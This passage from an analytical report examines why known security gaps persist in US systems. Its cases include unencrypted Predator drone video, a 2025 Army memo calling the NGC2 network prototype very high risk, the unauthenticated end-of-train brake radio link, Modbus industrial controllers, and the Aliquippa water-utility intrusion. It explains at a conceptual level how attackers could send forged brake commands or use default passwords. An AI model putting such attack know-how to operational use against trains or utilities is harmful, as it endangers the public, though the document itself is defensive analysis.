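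- Users of one laboratory sometimes waited eight weeks for access to a network, and officials said that this prevented them from using the stronger login. The deputy chief information officer had not known about the delays. After the auditors raised them, he cut the wait to about a week. Here the staff who knew about the problem and the official who could solve it were different people.
- The operating system on another laboratory network did not support smart cards, which is a genuine problem of backward compatibility. But the Pentagon had approved a substitute, a separate login token, in April 2017, and administrators only began testing it in September 2018. Old equipment does not explain those 17 months. Staff had considered a password sufficient.
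- The site without intrusion detection had a network device that was too weak to run it. Officials asked for money to replace the device in December 2017 and had not received approval by September 2018. This is good evidence for cost, because the request and the lack of an answer are both on record.
- The security manager for one group of sites said that they did not enforce encryption on removable media because their older systems could not handle it and they lacked the money for encryption software. Officials elsewhere said they had not known that encryption was required or available.

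One building also had a door whose sensor wrongly showed it as closed. Security staff had known about the problem for about four years. Camera footage showed an unauthorized person getting in by pulling the door open. Maintenance workers repaired it while the auditors were still there.

An earlier DoD Inspector General audit of seven contractor facilities, *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018), also found widespread weaknesses in network access and in the handling of known flaws.

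### Isolated weapons and well-informed testers

Weapons typically have no direct internet connection, as programme officials pointed out, which gives them some protection but does not rule out an attack. In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon kept out remote attackers but not insiders or what the Pentagon calls near-siders, people who can physically reach part of a system without permission to use it, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship. USB drives and discs can also carry an attack into an isolated system, and a weapon may depend on another system, such as an electrical supply, that does connect to the internet. Internal military networks are not safe either, since the Defense Science Board reported in 2013 that "the adversary is in our networks".

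GAO does not say where most of the test teams started from. If the two people who got in within an hour began with physical access to the weapon, their result is weak evidence of what a hacker in another country could do. The result would still matter for a weapon that contractors, maintenance crews and visitors can reach.

Officials also objected that the testers had inside information. The reply was that this only made up for the time and money a real enemy would have, and the limits on the tests support that reply. Most assessments last from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Some teams were not allowed to attack the contractor networks that the weapon relied on. The reports GAO reviewed also generally left out industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines.

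Inside information cannot explain the worst results, because anyone can find a default password on the internet. The missile-defence audit further weakens the officials' objection, because it shows that the military was not reliably protecting the kind of technical detail they thought an enemy would lack. The tests probably underestimate what a capable state could do, but they are weaker evidence of the danger from an amateur far away.

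### Progress and repeated problems since 2018

By 2021, the Pentagon had made some progress, but it was uneven. All five programmes in GAO's follow-up said they had filled their cybersecurity posts, and all had carried out or planned security tests during development. One had changed its design because of a test. In a wider review in 2020, however, GAO had found that 14 of 42 major programmes had not completed any cybersecurity assessment. More testing also does not guarantee more repairs, as the case of the programme with 20 known weaknesses shows.

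The contract problem has lasted longer. In 2021, GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps write guidance on including specific security requirements, and ways to check them, in contracts. The Air Force already had such guidance. According to GAO's follow-up record, the Army published its guidance in March 2022, but in May 2026 Navy officials still had none for the Navy or the Marine Corps. They expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation. The Navy had agreed with the idea in 2021 and objected only to a separate recommendation for the Marine Corps. Neither a launch date nor old equipment obviously explains the delay. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that GAO's June 2025 letter to the defence secretary still included weak cybersecurity practices among the department's unresolved problems.

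The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports every year on individual weapons and on testing itself. Its report for fiscal year 2024 described how hard it is to test whether systems in commercial clouds can withstand attack, while also "adapting to new operational and economic realities". According to the summary of the same report in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for cyber and other new threats.

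In the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E puts more emphasis on speed. It promises to combine tests that contractors and the military used to run separately, so that weapons reach the field sooner. It also says testers should look for cyber weaknesses early, when they are "significantly cheaper and easier to mitigate". If this works, faster fielding need not conflict with better security, because much of the cost of a late repair comes from finding the problem late.

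The 2025 report covers the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations. DOT&E could not judge how well it would withstand a cyberattack because nobody had collected enough data, and the office repeated recommendations it had made in 2023 and 2024. Cyber Command knows that it lacks the evidence to rule out serious security gaps, although the missing data do not prove that the architecture has a known one.

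### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, the defence secretary ordered a reorganisation of the test office. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites a GAO review, authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The test office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. This ratio is a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and the office also has military staff and outside analysts.

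GAO concluded in 2026 that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the programmes still on its list. Staff responsible for individual weapons said they now had more programmes to cover. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as finding that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight and warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

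The risk is greatest in the weapon programmes that the Pentagon is moving through fastest. Many use the middle tier of acquisition, a shortened route for developing and fielding weapons that GAO describes as a growing area. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) notes that middle-tier programmes fall outside the test office's formal mandate. It also reports that Congress had given the office 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had affected its testing, and that the office had not submitted the report by May 2026. GAO's 2026 assessment of the costliest weapon programmes, worth more than $2.4 trillion, describes a new Pentagon strategy for delivering weapons quickly.

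The cuts have therefore reduced the capacity to produce this kind of evidence, but nobody has yet measured how many cyber weaknesses go unreported as a result. The services' own test organisations can still find weaknesses without the office, so the loss is mainly in independent checking and reporting to Congress. If published reports contain fewer weaknesses after 2025, the cause could be safer weapons or fewer people looking for weaknesses.

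### Limits of the audits

GAO deliberately kept some details of the unnamed weapons vague, and the Inspector General's published report blacks out the site names and the numbers of network flaws. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the programme with 20 weaknesses eventually fixed them, match that programme to a public case such as the unencrypted video from Predator drones, or tell whether the password cracked in nine seconds protected something vital.

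The auditors did not choose the 5 missile-defence sites at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many of the other 99 had the same problems. GAO's 2021 sample has no Air Force programmes because the pandemic restricted the auditors' access to classified information. The Air Force was the only service with detailed guidance on contracts, but it did not issue this until 2019, so its contracts from 2015 and 2016 might have looked no better. The finding that nearly all tested programmes had serious weaknesses is stronger because it covers every major programme that went through operational testing in those years, not only the nine whose staff GAO interviewed.

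The officials' reasons are the least reliable part of these audits. Officials were explaining failures in their own programmes to outside auditors, and they usually blamed someone else, such as the people who wrote the requirements, the testers or the contractor. They may have been right, but GAO published few documents from the time of the decisions that would confirm their accounts. The repairs that site staff made while the Inspector General's auditors were present are better evidence. They show that some gaps needed only an official who knew about the delay, a change to 33 accounts, or a door repair.

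## Two military case histories: drone video and an Army command network

Two American military systems have a fuller public record than the unnamed weapons in GAO's audits. Predator drones sent out unencrypted video for more than a decade after the Pentagon learned that strangers could watch it. In September 2025, an Army official listed basic protections missing from a new battlefield network, and within a month the Army said it had dealt with the problems.

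### The Predator's open video link

The Predator is a remotely piloted aircraft that American forces used over Bosnia in the 1990s and later over Iraq and Afghanistan. The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *Intercepting Predator Video* that the military always encrypted the link pilots use to fly the Predator. But the aircraft sent its video to the ground unencrypted, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver could watch.

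The United States had known about this weakness since it first built the Predator, according to *UAV video remains free to download*. In Bosnia, people picked up the video with ordinary satellite television equipment, and some said it was easier to receive than the Disney Channel.

The audience for the video grew during the war in Afghanistan. At first, ground troops there had to radio the air force and ask what a drone could see. StrategyPage's *Another Non-Problem Hits The Headlines* (2012) describes how the air force built a prototype receiver called ROVER in two weeks, and Special Forces took it back to Afghanistan. A backpack version entered service in late 2004. According to a supplier's announcement in SatNews (2009), nearly 8,000 ROVERs were in use by March 2009.

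In 2004 and 2005, members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, discussed the lack of encryption. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) repeats a Wall Street Journal account based on two officers who knew of the talks. The main worry was that Russia or China might intercept the video, alter it and feed the false version to commanders. Officials assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw, and senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concerns.

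American forces later found hours of drone video on the laptops of captured militants in Iraq. The militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, which anyone could buy online for $25.95. There was no evidence that the militants could control the aircraft. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the first laptop to December 2008 and further finds to July 2009, but De Luce dates the first to July 2009.

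The earlier date fits better with the Pentagon's next step. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Imagery Transmitted by Airborne Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Control Communications* (2011) cites an internal policy memo of 7 April 2009 on encrypting drone communications. The memo came about four months after the December laptop and eight months before the public heard of the problem.

The Wall Street Journal published the story in December 2009. An anonymous defence official called the problem "an old issue that's been addressed". But Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force said encrypting video from the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, would take until at least 2014. By October 2012, the military was only 30 to 50 per cent of the way through. If it had started from nothing in December 2009, it would have finished between 2015 and 2019 at that pace.

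Budget documents also show delays and rising costs. In the US Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), the Predator's new encrypted video radio was due to finish development in fiscal year 2012 at a total cost of $5.4 million. The US Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) gave a total of $10.2 million and showed development continuing into early 2014, which left little time to install the radio across the fleet that year.

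The Air Force does not seem to have announced whether or when it finished encrypting its drone video. Its *MQ-9 Development and Fielding*, a Reaper budget document for fiscal year 2019, still listed data-link encryption among continuing upgrades. Budget offices often reuse these descriptions, so this is not good evidence that any Reaper was still sending unencrypted video.

### Why distributing keys is harder than encrypting

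Modern electronics can easily scramble a video signal. The aircraft and the receiver both need a key, a secret number that scrambles and unscrambles the picture. The hard part is getting the key to everyone who should have it and nobody else. Someone has to produce each key, guard it, transport it, load it and eventually destroy it.

Schneier explains that this was manageable for the link that controlled the aircraft, because the pilots sat at desks on American bases. But the people who needed the video had different nationalities, security clearances and equipment, and they kept moving.

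Suppose, for illustration, that 20 aircraft and 1,000 receivers share one key. If a soldier loses a receiver, whoever finds it can watch the video from all 20 aircraft. Technicians then have to load a new key into every aircraft and the other 999 receivers, and any unit they miss loses its video. Giving each aircraft its own key reduces the damage from one lost receiver, but a unit can't watch video from a drone whose key it doesn't have.

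Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist, pointed out in a comment on Schneier's essay that satellite television companies have a partial solution. Each receiver has its own permanent key. The broadcaster encrypts the picture with a temporary key, then sends each authorised receiver a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. If someone steals a receiver, the broadcaster can stop sending it new keys without affecting the others.

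Another commenter objected that the military often doesn't know who is watching, because some ground stations can receive but not transmit. A third suggested registering every receiver's serial number in advance. That would deal with lost receivers, but an allied unit with unregistered equipment still couldn't watch the video.

Secrecy rules made the problem harder. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption standards for the military, had designed its methods to defeat Soviet intelligence. Those methods would require special handling for the receivers and security clearances for all their users. David Kahn, who ran a company selling encrypted communications software, gave a similar explanation in Fox Business' *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks*, saying that soldiers without clearances needed the video. He was also promoting his own product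 as a compromise.

### The argument for leaving the video open

Schneier argued that sending the video without encryption was "almost certainly the right decision". A militant who happens on a stream may not recognise the place or know what the aircraft is looking for. But if a soldier's encryption key is missing or out of date, he loses the video when he needs it, and commanders may be unable to share it with allies or move a drone quickly to a new area.

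The argument depends on how often each harm occurs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that problems with encryption keys would deprive troops of video on 30 of every 1,000 missions, while eavesdropping would spoil 5. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, unencrypted video is the better choice. If cheap software then spreads among the enemy and eavesdropping spoils 60 missions per 1,000, encryption becomes better, even though distributing keys is no easier. A security gap that was a reasonable wartime choice can therefore become a mistake within a few years.

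Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, said in December 2009 that he had no reports of operational damage, which is some evidence that the harm was small. But such damage is hard to detect, because a target who leaves after seeing his own house on a screen looks much like one who left by chance. Defence analysts said that the video could show important targets that they were being watched. Commenters on Schneier's essay added that the signal carried the aircraft's position and altitude, and that regular viewers could learn what the Americans considered a target.

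Schneier wrote beneath the essay that he did not have nearly enough information for a full threat analysis. He preferred a third option, lighter commercial-grade encryption with keys that soldiers without clearances could carry in their pockets or read out over an insecure telephone line. This would stop someone using a $26 program, though not a capable state.

The Pentagon's 2011 instruction keeps part of his argument. It generally requires encryption for drone video but lets a region's senior commander approve exceptions "to meet operational necessity". It also exempts drones under 20 pounds until encryption is technically and financially feasible. An operational exception now needs that commander's approval, whereas in 2004 the open link was standard.

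### Testing the explanations against the dates

Air Force leaders said they had to accept the gap's risk to get as many drones as possible to desperate ground commanders. IEEE Spectrum, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that encryption would have delayed the Predator's deployment. Schedule pressure is a plausible reason for the original design, and ROVER's two-week development shows how urgently troops wanted the video. But the Pentagon was sending more drones to Afghanistan when it issued its encryption policy in 2009. Demand had not eased, so schedule pressure alone can't explain why the policy came then and not in 2004.

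The receivers already in use don't explain the timing either. The military had no ROVERs when people in Bosnia watched the video and thousands when the Pentagon ordered encryption, so the repair had become harder. StrategyPage's *The Down Side Of A Good Hack* (2010) reports that existing military radios could not handle encrypted video when the air force improvised ROVER. The Predator's proprietary link was also not readily compatible with common encryption systems. Both problems would have made early encryption difficult, but by March 2009 a supplier was offering an encryption unit that troops could attach to a ROVER without tools.

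Old equipment better explains the slow progress after 2009. Both the aircraft and the receivers needed new hardware. Because a drone can carry only limited weight, adding an encryption box often meant removing something else.

Keys and clearances were barriers partly because of government policy. The 2011 instruction let units encrypt unclassified video with software, although the NSA still had to supply the keys. This was closer to the lighter encryption Schneier wanted. He had doubted that the military could finish even by 2014 unless the NSA relaxed its rules. By October 2012 the NSA had relaxed them somewhat, but at least half the work remained, so key distribution was not the only obstacle.

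The instruction also made the NSA responsible for approving the equipment and managing the keys, the armed services for installing the equipment, and a separate Pentagon office for the timetable. A unit that wanted encrypted video could not have arranged all this by itself.

Cost is hard to judge. Encryption would have raised the Predator's price, but IEEE Spectrum gives no figure. Developing the encrypted video radio took about 2.5% of the $402.6 million the Air Force expected to spend in total on Predator research and development. That share excludes buying and installing the radios, which may have cost far more. Officials did not say anyone had refused them the money.

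The dates best support the explanation that the military mistakenly believed local enemies could not exploit the link. Senior officers discussed the gap in 2004 and 2005 but largely left insurgents out of consideration, and no general encryption policy followed. If the December 2008 date is right, the policy came within about four months of clear proof that insurgents were watching. The drones, the encryption keys and the demands of the war had changed little.

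The belief was also a poor one, because people in Bosnia had already watched the video on television equipment. The officers may have considered Bosnia irrelevant because viewers there had found the video by chance and had not obviously used it to fight.

The 2011 budget document suggests that the military began to address the flaw before it found the laptop, contrary to the claim De Luce repeats. By October 2009, the Air Force had spent about $25 million on a new Predator data link that included encryption and carried more data. The 2011 instruction, which prescribes an encryption module, also cites a January 2007 advisory on the module's uses. Engineers had probably been developing encryption for years without much urgency from their superiors before the laptops made it a priority.

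### The Army's memo on its new command network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders so they can share data and make decisions faster. In July 2025, the Army awarded Anduril, which makes drones and military software, $100 million for a prototype. Anduril's partners included Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. The US Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* quotes a general describing a relationship with industry built on "shared purpose, speed, and trust". Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

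On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was the prototype's authorising official and chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. In the memo, Chiulli told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access undetected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), which carries the Reuters report.

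The system lacked basic protections. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. Chiulli wrote that "we cannot control who sees what". The system also kept no log of what users did, and it ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed assessment.

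The memo also contains the kind of evidence on schedule pressure that GAO's 2018 audit lacked, because an official with authority over the system wrote it at the time. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes it as describing a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a proper process. But Chiulli wrote that there "seems to be" a rush, which is an impression, and the published extracts don't show anyone choosing to skip access controls to meet a date.

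Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That can be true even if the memo is accurate, because the memo covered the whole system and other firms' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce the risks. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) summarises his statement as saying that the Army addressed the issues immediately.

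The repairs may well have been quick, since adding permissions and logs to new software is much easier than refitting aircraft. But the assurance came from the seller and the office responsible for the Army's networks, and neither published a second assessment to compare with the first.

### What happened to the network in 2026

Anduril did not slow down after the memo. In October 2025, Zach Kramer, who runs its mission command office, said the company was not waiting for "some sort of perfect system" (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December Congress was moving to hold back half of the programme's development money until the Army reported on the programme. The newspaper presents this as a demand for proof that the system worked, with security at most part of that demand.

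In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports overheated equipment and fairly frequent connection problems, but the Army called the exercise a success and decided to supply parts of the system to more units. The US Army's *Army leaders* quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough".

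Officials described a much stricter security process than the one in the memo. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), the official in charge of the programme says every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside the tests over the previous year. During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it.

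Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning. That claim is hard to reconcile with a memo describing unassessed applications and no record of users' actions. The officials' account of the later process is more believable because they gave specific steps and an example.

The tests also showed that security measures can hinder soldiers. An early version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the suppliers to change it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. As with Predator video, the protection could have kept out the people it was meant to serve, but here a redesign removed much of the conflict between security and ease of use.

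It is not publicly known whether the Army closed all the gaps in the memo. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined the programme's schedule and costs, not its security. It does mention that an Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events. GAO also found that the Army had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but no detailed schedule or estimate of the total cost. According to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans* (2026), the Pentagon replied that the schedule was no longer a problem. The programme's head acknowledged that later units would get less time to learn the system than the two divisions that tested it.

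By September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas was replacing its older network with the basic parts of NGC2. In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). It also awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Unassessed applications had been one of the memo's main complaints, so these purchases will test whether the new checks can keep up.

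### Accepting gaps in a prototype

The security gaps in the 2025 prototype are easier to justify than the open Predator link. A prototype has few users, no enemy is normally attacking it, and its builders expect to change it. An early assessment is meant to find serious weaknesses, and this one found them in September 2025, a year before the wider rollout. Judged by whether it was in real use, the prototype was still in testing when Chiulli signed the memo.

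This defence has limits. A prototype that holds real secrets can leak them, and the memo warned that any user could misuse classified information. Developers may also come to rely on open access, as they did with early Windows. Finally, a prototype can be used in war, as the first ROVER was when Special Forces took it to Afghanistan. Within a few years, the military had thousands of its successors to convert.

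A promise to fix a prototype later is more convincing if someone can block its wider use until it is fixed. Chiulli, as authorising official, had at least the formal power to refuse permission. The published parts of the memo do not make wider use conditional on repairs, and it is unclear whether the Army set such a condition before III Armored Corps received the system.

Delaying the new network would also have been risky. In 2015, the Pentagon's test office warned that WIN-T, an earlier Army network already in service, "continues to demonstrate cybersecurity vulnerabilities" (Fortune, 2016). If the old network is also weak, a delay leaves soldiers exposed for longer. That supports replacing the old network soon, but it is a poor reason to omit controls that the Army says it could add within weeks.

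### The two cases compared

| Cause | Predator video | NGC2 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | A good reason for the original design, but the demand was still high when the Pentagon ordered encryption | The memo describes a rush, and Army leaders continued to stress speed |
| Backward compatibility | Explains much of the delay after 2009 | Little sign of it in new software |
| Cost | Price of the full repair unknown; extra weight displaced other equipment | Little sign of it, if the repairs took only weeks |
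| Mistaken beliefs about attackers | Best explanation for the lack of urgency before the laptops | No sign in the memo, which warned of both insiders and outside attackers |
| Divided responsibility | The NSA managed keys while the services owned the equipment | Other firms' applications ran without an Army security assessment |

Schedule pressure is better supported in the NGC2 case, and mistaken beliefs in the Predator case. The NGC2 evidence is thinner because it comes mainly from extracts of one memo and from replies by people with a stake in the programme.

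The difference in repair time fits the prediction in *Sell First, Fix Later* that cheap remote updates encourage early release. Anduril could correct its software between monthly tests, but the Air Force had to fit new radios to aircraft that commanders wanted to keep flying and supply matching receivers and encryption keys to troops on the ground.

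## Case histories from infrastructure: trains, industrial controllers and emergency radios

American freight trains rely on tens of thousands of radios owned by many companies. As with the military's drone receivers, replacing one device cannot make the signal secure.

### The radio link at the end of a train

A freight train brakes by air pressure. The Federal Railroad Administration's 1997 rule, *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices*, explains that a pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train. To brake, the engineer lets air out at the front, and the drop in pressure travels back and applies the brakes on each car. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the train stops. But if something blocks the pipe, the pressure drop may never reach the cars behind the blockage.

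Crew members could once apply the brakes from the caboose, the last car of the train. Railroads replaced the caboose with a radio device that reports the air pressure to the locomotive. Early versions could only send, but later ones also receive, so the engineer can trigger emergency braking at the back of the train.

In 1992, Congress told the federal railroad regulator to require two-way end-of-train devices. Two years later, a train without one ran into another train in California's Cajon Pass, and in 1996 a derailment in the same pass killed two crew members. The regulator counted 26 accidents that the devices might have prevented, and its rule requiring them took effect in July 1997.

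The rear device can't verify that a command came from its own locomotive. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cyber-defence agency, warns that an attacker's command could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol.

### Why an error-detecting code is not authentication

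Each message on the link carries a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.

A simple checksum would be the last digit of the sum of a message's digits. For the message 472, the sum is 13, so the sender transmits 472 followed by 3. If interference turns the 7 into a 1, the digits add up to 7, which doesn't match the 3, so the receiver notices the error. But anyone who knows the rule can send a false message, such as 991, with the correct checksum, 9. The trains use a much better formula, called a BCH code, but it contains no secret either.

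Authentication needs a secret key that only the genuine sender and receiver have. The sender calculates the check value from the message and the key, so someone without the key can't produce it. The message also needs a counter or timestamp; otherwise an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again later.

In the 1990s, the regulator drafted a requirement that a rear device obey only the front unit of its own train. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, asked for more leeway because some railroads wanted to trigger the brakes from elsewhere if a crew became disabled. The regulator agreed, as long as railroads could do this securely, and changed the text to "a properly associated front unit". It did not require cryptographic proof of that association.

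### The warnings and the industry's response

Neil Smith, a security researcher, found the weakness in 2012 while working with a predecessor of CISA, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. They spent several years trying to persuade the AAR to fix it. Smith says the AAR wanted proof from outside the laboratory, which would have been hard to provide without endangering a train.

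The dispute became public in January 2016, when the *Boston Review* published an article based largely on Smith's claims. Tom Farmer, an AAR security official, called the article inaccurate and said that freight railroads had never had a "cyber-driven derailment". His reply mostly concerned a newer safety system and did not address the end-of-train link (Morris, 2016, *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities*). Farmer confirmed that the industry had no formal, shared standards for network security.

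Another researcher, Eric Reuter, found the same flaw in 2018 and presented it at the DEF CON hacker conference. Smith later learned that someone had apparently reported it to the AAR as early as 2005. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, repeats this date but seems to rely on Smith's account. The 2012 date has better support, because a CISA official told SecurityWeek that the rail industry had "understood and monitored" the problem for more than a decade.

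Smith and CISA disagree about how dangerous the flaw is. Smith says that someone with equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from far away, or even shut down the national railway. The CISA official replied that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. But in its advisory, CISA rated the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and described the attack as having low complexity.

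Both can be partly right. Expertise is a weak long-term barrier, because once one person has the knowledge, others can use it. But the attacker has to be within radio range, and shutting down a whole country's railways would take transmitters in many places. CISA knew of no attack on the link, but in 2023 somebody disrupted 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting false stop commands on a different, similarly unprotected radio system.

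### The replacement

In April 2025, three months before CISA's advisory, the supplier Ondas (2025) announced that the AAR had chosen a new radio standard for these devices. Ondas estimated that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices would need upgrades, beginning in 2026. According to FDD, Smith expects a full replacement to take more than five years and cost more than $7 billion.

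That is about $100,000 for each of the 70,000 devices, which seems high for a radio. The estimate may include labour and time out of service, or it may be too high. Smith has criticised the industry for years, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its costs.

By December 2026, neither the AAR nor any large railroad appears to have announced how many devices it had replaced. Ondas (2025) reported in its third-quarter results that several of the largest railroads had begun working with it on field trials for "new critical applications", which may or may not include end-of-train devices. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it currently plans no software fix because the weakness is in the protocol. If replacement began in 2026 and takes five years, it will finish in 2031 at the earliest, 19 years after Smith found the flaw.

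Security was probably only one reason for the change. FDD credits continuing pressure from CISA, but Ondas had been developing the standard since 2020 and mainly advertised it as a way to run longer trains. In *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability* (Stephens, 2025), an AAR spokeswoman likewise emphasised better communication along the train and greater reliability.

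### How an installed base delays a repair

Suppose a railroad buys a rear device that can check a secret key. The device may run behind a new locomotive that has the key one day and an old one that doesn't the next. If it rejects the old locomotive's commands, the train loses its rear emergency brake and, under the 1997 rule, may have to slow to 30 miles per hour. So the railroad sets the device to also accept commands sent without the key.

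That setting removes most of the protection, because an attacker can bypass the new check by sending a message in the old format. The railroad can turn off the old format only once nearly every locomotive the device might be used with is new. Until then, early buyers have paid for security they can't fully use, so each company has a reason to let the others buy first.

A better design would let the crew determine, when they link the two units, whether the rear device accepts messages in the old format. If both units were new, the rear device would reject those messages for that trip. This would protect some trains early on, but the last buyers would still benefit more than the first.

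For example, suppose ten railroads each own 100 locomotives and 100 rear devices, which they pool and pair at random to make up 1,000 trains. Replacing each unit costs $1,000. These figures are invented.

| Railroads that have converted | Total spent | Trains protected if new devices always accept old messages | Trains protected if two new units reject old messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 0 | 10 |
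| 5 | $1 million | 0 | 250 |
| 9 | $1.8 million | 0 | 810 |
| 10 | $2 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even with the better design, the first railroad spends $20,000 for each train it protects. The tenth spends the same total but protects another 190 trains, at about $1,050 each.

Railroads don't mix their equipment at random, so a company that kept its new locomotives and rear devices together on its own routes could protect those trains immediately. The problem is worst where companies exchange equipment, as they did in the 1990s, when some complained that they couldn't charge the batteries of devices from other lines.

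A common deadline helps because nobody gains by waiting. After Congress required two-way devices, the railroads committed to equipping the vast majority of the affected trains by July 1997. But the same law declared that every two-way device bought before the rule already met the standard, which protected existing equipment. Deadlines can also slip. Railroads got up to five more years to install the newer safety system that Farmer had defended. In January 2016, that system was running on 31% of AAR members' locomotives.

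Compatibility explains why the replacement will take years, but not why it didn't start soon after 2012. CISA's list of affected products includes Wabtec's NG3, NG4 and NG5 devices, which appear to be successive generations. If the industry had agreed on a secure mode in 2012, manufacturers could have built it into new devices and kept it disabled until enough trains had it. Assuming a device lasts 15 years, ordinary replacement would have put the secure mode in about 87% of devices by 2025.

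An AAR committee maintains the protocol, so a manufacturer could not make that change alone. The AAR also represents the railroads that would have paid for it. CISA can warn railroads but does not regulate them. Divided responsibility and the demand for proof from a real accident therefore explain the late start better than old equipment does.

### Industrial controllers that trust every message

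An industrial controller is a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. Many controllers take their instructions through Modbus, a protocol that the American company Modicon introduced in 1979 for machines wired together inside a plant. Modbus included an error check for electrical noise but no authentication. Checking who had sent a command would have put more load on slow processors and added very little protection, because anyone who could reach the wires could usually reach the valves as well.

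Plant owners later connected these networks to office computers and sometimes to the internet, which made the original threat model wrong even though the protocol had hardly changed. The organisation that maintains Modbus published a secure version in 2018, but controllers can stay in service for decades. A new controller that works with old equipment may still have to accept unauthenticated commands. The same could happen to any widely used protocol, including those that now connect AI models to tools.

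*OT:ICEFALL* (2022), a study by the security company Forescout, shows that insecure designs were still common in industrial equipment. It reported 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers. It called the products "insecure by design" because many of the flaws were missing or weak protections, not programming mistakes. About 38% of the flaws could expose login details, and 21% could let an attacker change a device's built-in software. Ten years earlier, a project called Basecamp had publicised similar weaknesses in industrial controllers.

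Of the affected product families, 74% had some form of security certification. This fits Anderson's warning about evaluations that vendors pay for. Another possible explanation is that a certificate may cover only certain functions, or the way a company develops its products, and a buyer may take it to mean more. The researchers did not test a random sample, so the figure does not show that 74% of certified products are insecure. Forescout also sells products that monitor industrial networks, so it benefits when buyers worry about the security of those networks.

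Forescout also argued that manufacturers and buyers had long treated missing authentication as a normal feature. Such weaknesses were often missing from public catalogues of flaws, so a plant could install every available patch and its controllers would still accept commands from anyone on its network. Owners usually compensate by separating the controllers from other networks, which can work well as long as they know about every connection.

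### Attacks on water utilities

In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies attributed the attack to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group had targeted internet-exposed controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, many of which used the manufacturer's default password. The agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 at American water and wastewater facilities.

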